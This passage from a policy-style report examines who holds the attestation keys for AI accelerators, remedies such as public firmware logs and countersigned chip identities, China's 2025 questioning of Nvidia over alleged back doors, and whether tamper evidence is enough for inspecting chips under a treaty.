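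Someone who stole the key a manufacturer uses to certify new chips could do far more damage, because they could certify any number of imitations as genuine. Revoking the key would also invalidate the certificates of all the genuine chips that depend on it, so the manufacturer would have to certify them again.

### Who holds the keys and checks the evidence

| Accelerator | Who vouches for its identity | Who usually runs it | Who can check the evidence |
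|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google | Google | Google |
| AWS Trainium | AWS, for the server only | AWS | AWS or the customer, using AWS's evidence |
| AMD Instinct | AMD | Cloud companies and other buyers | No public procedure for the GPU |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei, in the GuardAIn design | Buyers and Huawei's own cloud | No public procedure |

Google and Amazon each design their own chips, run the data centres and check the attestation, so an outsider learns only what they choose to show. NCC Group reached much the same conclusion about Google's Private AI Compute. A domestic regulator can partly make up for this by demanding records, questioning staff and punishing false statements, but a foreign government usually lacks these powers.

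A dishonest operator of AMD GPUs would need AMD's help or a stolen key to forge an attestation, but AMD itself could vouch for a fake machine. Allen and colleagues write that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations for a trusted execution environment they control. The two could add such a machine to a network, perhaps unnoticed, though this would not necessarily let them read data on the genuine machines.

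A government could put the same pressure on Huawei. In the GuardAIn design, Huawei also programs the chips' root keys, so it could keep copies and use them to imitate a particular chip it had sold. Google's Titan chips and Graphcore's prototype reduce this risk by generating their own secrets, which the manufacturer never needs to see.

### Remedies that need no new silicon

Google could let an outside verifier check its TPUs without changing the chips. The verifier would send its own nonces and decide for itself whether the TPUs pass, as an Intel service already does for one of Google's products. Google would have to publish the TPUs' certificates and the reference values for their firmware, and pass each nonce to the root of trust. Google could then no longer hide altered TPU firmware by changing the central service that issues credentials. An outside verifier would add less for Trainium,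 because the evidence would still come from AWS's hypervisor.

The verifier also needs to know that everyone is getting the same reference values. Otherwise a manufacturer could send one country a special version of the firmware, along with a matching hash. To prevent this, the manufacturer can record the hash of every release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and verifiers can refuse any firmware whose hash isn't in the log.

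Such a log usually arranges its entries in a tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash represents the whole log. In a log of a million releases, the manufacturer can prove that one is included by supplying about 20 hashes. Verifiers compare their top hashes to detect whether the manufacturer has shown them different logs. Google and Apple already keep public ledgers for their private AI services. To judge whether logged firmware is harmless, inspectors also need its source code and a way to rebuild the firmware and get the same hash.

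Audits can check things that signatures don't cover. O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Auditors could watch the factory create identity keys and inspect where the manufacturer stores its signing keys. They could also test chips bought from ordinary stock, which the manufacturer has had no chance to prepare.

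A second party can also countersign each chip's identity. Sakurai designed a scheme of this kind to show which organisation manages a server:

1. The organisation reads the processor's unique number from evidence signed by its manufacturer.
2. It puts that number in a certificate and signs the certificate with its own key.
3. A verifier later checks the manufacturer's evidence and the organisation's certificate, and accepts the machine only if the numbers match.
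4. If the organisation sells the machine or suspects an attack, it revokes its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

Sakurai's prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm server processors, though it uses an emulator for Arm, and it adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on an Intel machine. AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD can give a registered cloud company a signing key whose certificate identifies the company, and Intel lets a machine's owner sign an endorsement.

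Ordinary attestation shows which software is running but not whose machine it is running on, and the scheme addresses that gap. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting the connection to a compromised machine.

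For governance, the countersigning organisation could be an inspectorate that registers each accelerator before export or during a visit. A manufacturer could then no longer add imaginary chips to the fleet, because they would lack the inspectorate's signature. The manufacturer could still certify a second key under a registered chip's number, so the inspectorate should sign the chip's permanent public key as well as its number. Sakurai uses only the number because processors change their attestation keys with each security update, but a Caliptra-style root of trust also has a top key that never changes.

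Countersigning would not stop an owner who extracts the key from a registered chip. Sakurai assumes that the countersigning organisation also guards the machine, but an inspectorate would not guard it. The inspectorate's certificate would prove that inspectors had once seen the chip, but not that nobody had opened it since.

### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The statement cites US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It does not describe any back door that the regulator had found.

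US politicians had given China grounds for suspicion. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster was planning legislation requiring regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. The US government's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring the location features of AI chips. That same month, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones.

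A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs estimates that a company would probably be fined no more than 500,000 yuan. The greater threat was a formal security review, because suspicion alone can cost a chipmaker far more than a fine. When the US memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

Nvidia answered the same day that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that any hidden control would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, and cited flaws researchers had found in the Clipper chip of the 1990s. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to optional monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. The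 location software it confirmed that December fits that description.

Nvidia's security argument is strong against a secret switch that one party controls, but weaker against an openly documented check whose code the buyer can inspect. The line between hardware and software is also less clear than Nvidia suggests. A chipmaker that can sign firmware updates could add a licence check to a chip that has no hardware kill switch, so the buyer has to trust whoever holds the signing key either way.

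By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite US government approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If Chinese companies buy more of Huawei's Ascend chips instead, foreign inspectors will depend more on Huawei's keys.

China could distrust keys held by AMD or Google because the United States might order those companies to sign firmware that spies on a chip's owner or shuts the chip down. The United States, in turn, could fear that China would order Huawei to use its keys to certify false reports. Countersigned identities and public logs would make false reports harder to produce but would not remove the power to shut a chip down.

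Caliptra can also require the owner's signature on firmware, so a Chinese owner could refuse any American firmware it had not inspected. But the owner could also refuse an update that added a location check or a meter, so a treaty would have to specify which updates each side must accept.

Reporting is easier for a state to accept than remote shutdown. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their facilities.

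### Is it enough to detect tampering?

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can break into it. Tamper evidence is a weaker standard, under which an attacker may succeed but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that they did. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states, as it is for the IAEA.

The argument is convincing for a treaty whose members want to appear honest. A state that secretly alters its chips has to hide the damage on all of them, because inspectors need to find it only once. If a state has altered 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it has altered 10 per cent, they need to examine only 29 for about the same chance.

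Inspectors could start with existing chips, because seals and cameras can go on the outside of servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, and the methods it lists include video surveillance and seals. It adds that these methods don't prevent tampering, so they also need enforcement.

Seals matter more in a data centre than at a uranium plant. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation would leave no physical trace, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. Inspectors in a data centre would have to rely on the chips' own records, and seals would help show that nobody had interfered with the hardware that produced them.

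The seals have to cover the whole server, because DDRop works through the host's memory and an inspector who examined only the accelerator would miss it. Technicians also need to open servers for repairs, so inspectors would have to distinguish repairs from attacks, perhaps by watching recordings of the work. A seal would not reveal a back door that the manufacturer had built in.

Inspections also have to be frequent. An Ironwood pod can pass the EU's compute threshold within a week, so if inspectors came monthly, a state could break the seals just after one visit and finish a large training run before the next. Cameras that transmit continuously would give earlier warning, but the treaty's members would still need to agree on how to respond.

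Tamper evidence is much less useful for export controls. Smugglers won't show inspectors a stolen chip, so they can break its seals without being detected. The exporter has to rely on the chip's resistance to attack, or notice when it stops responding.
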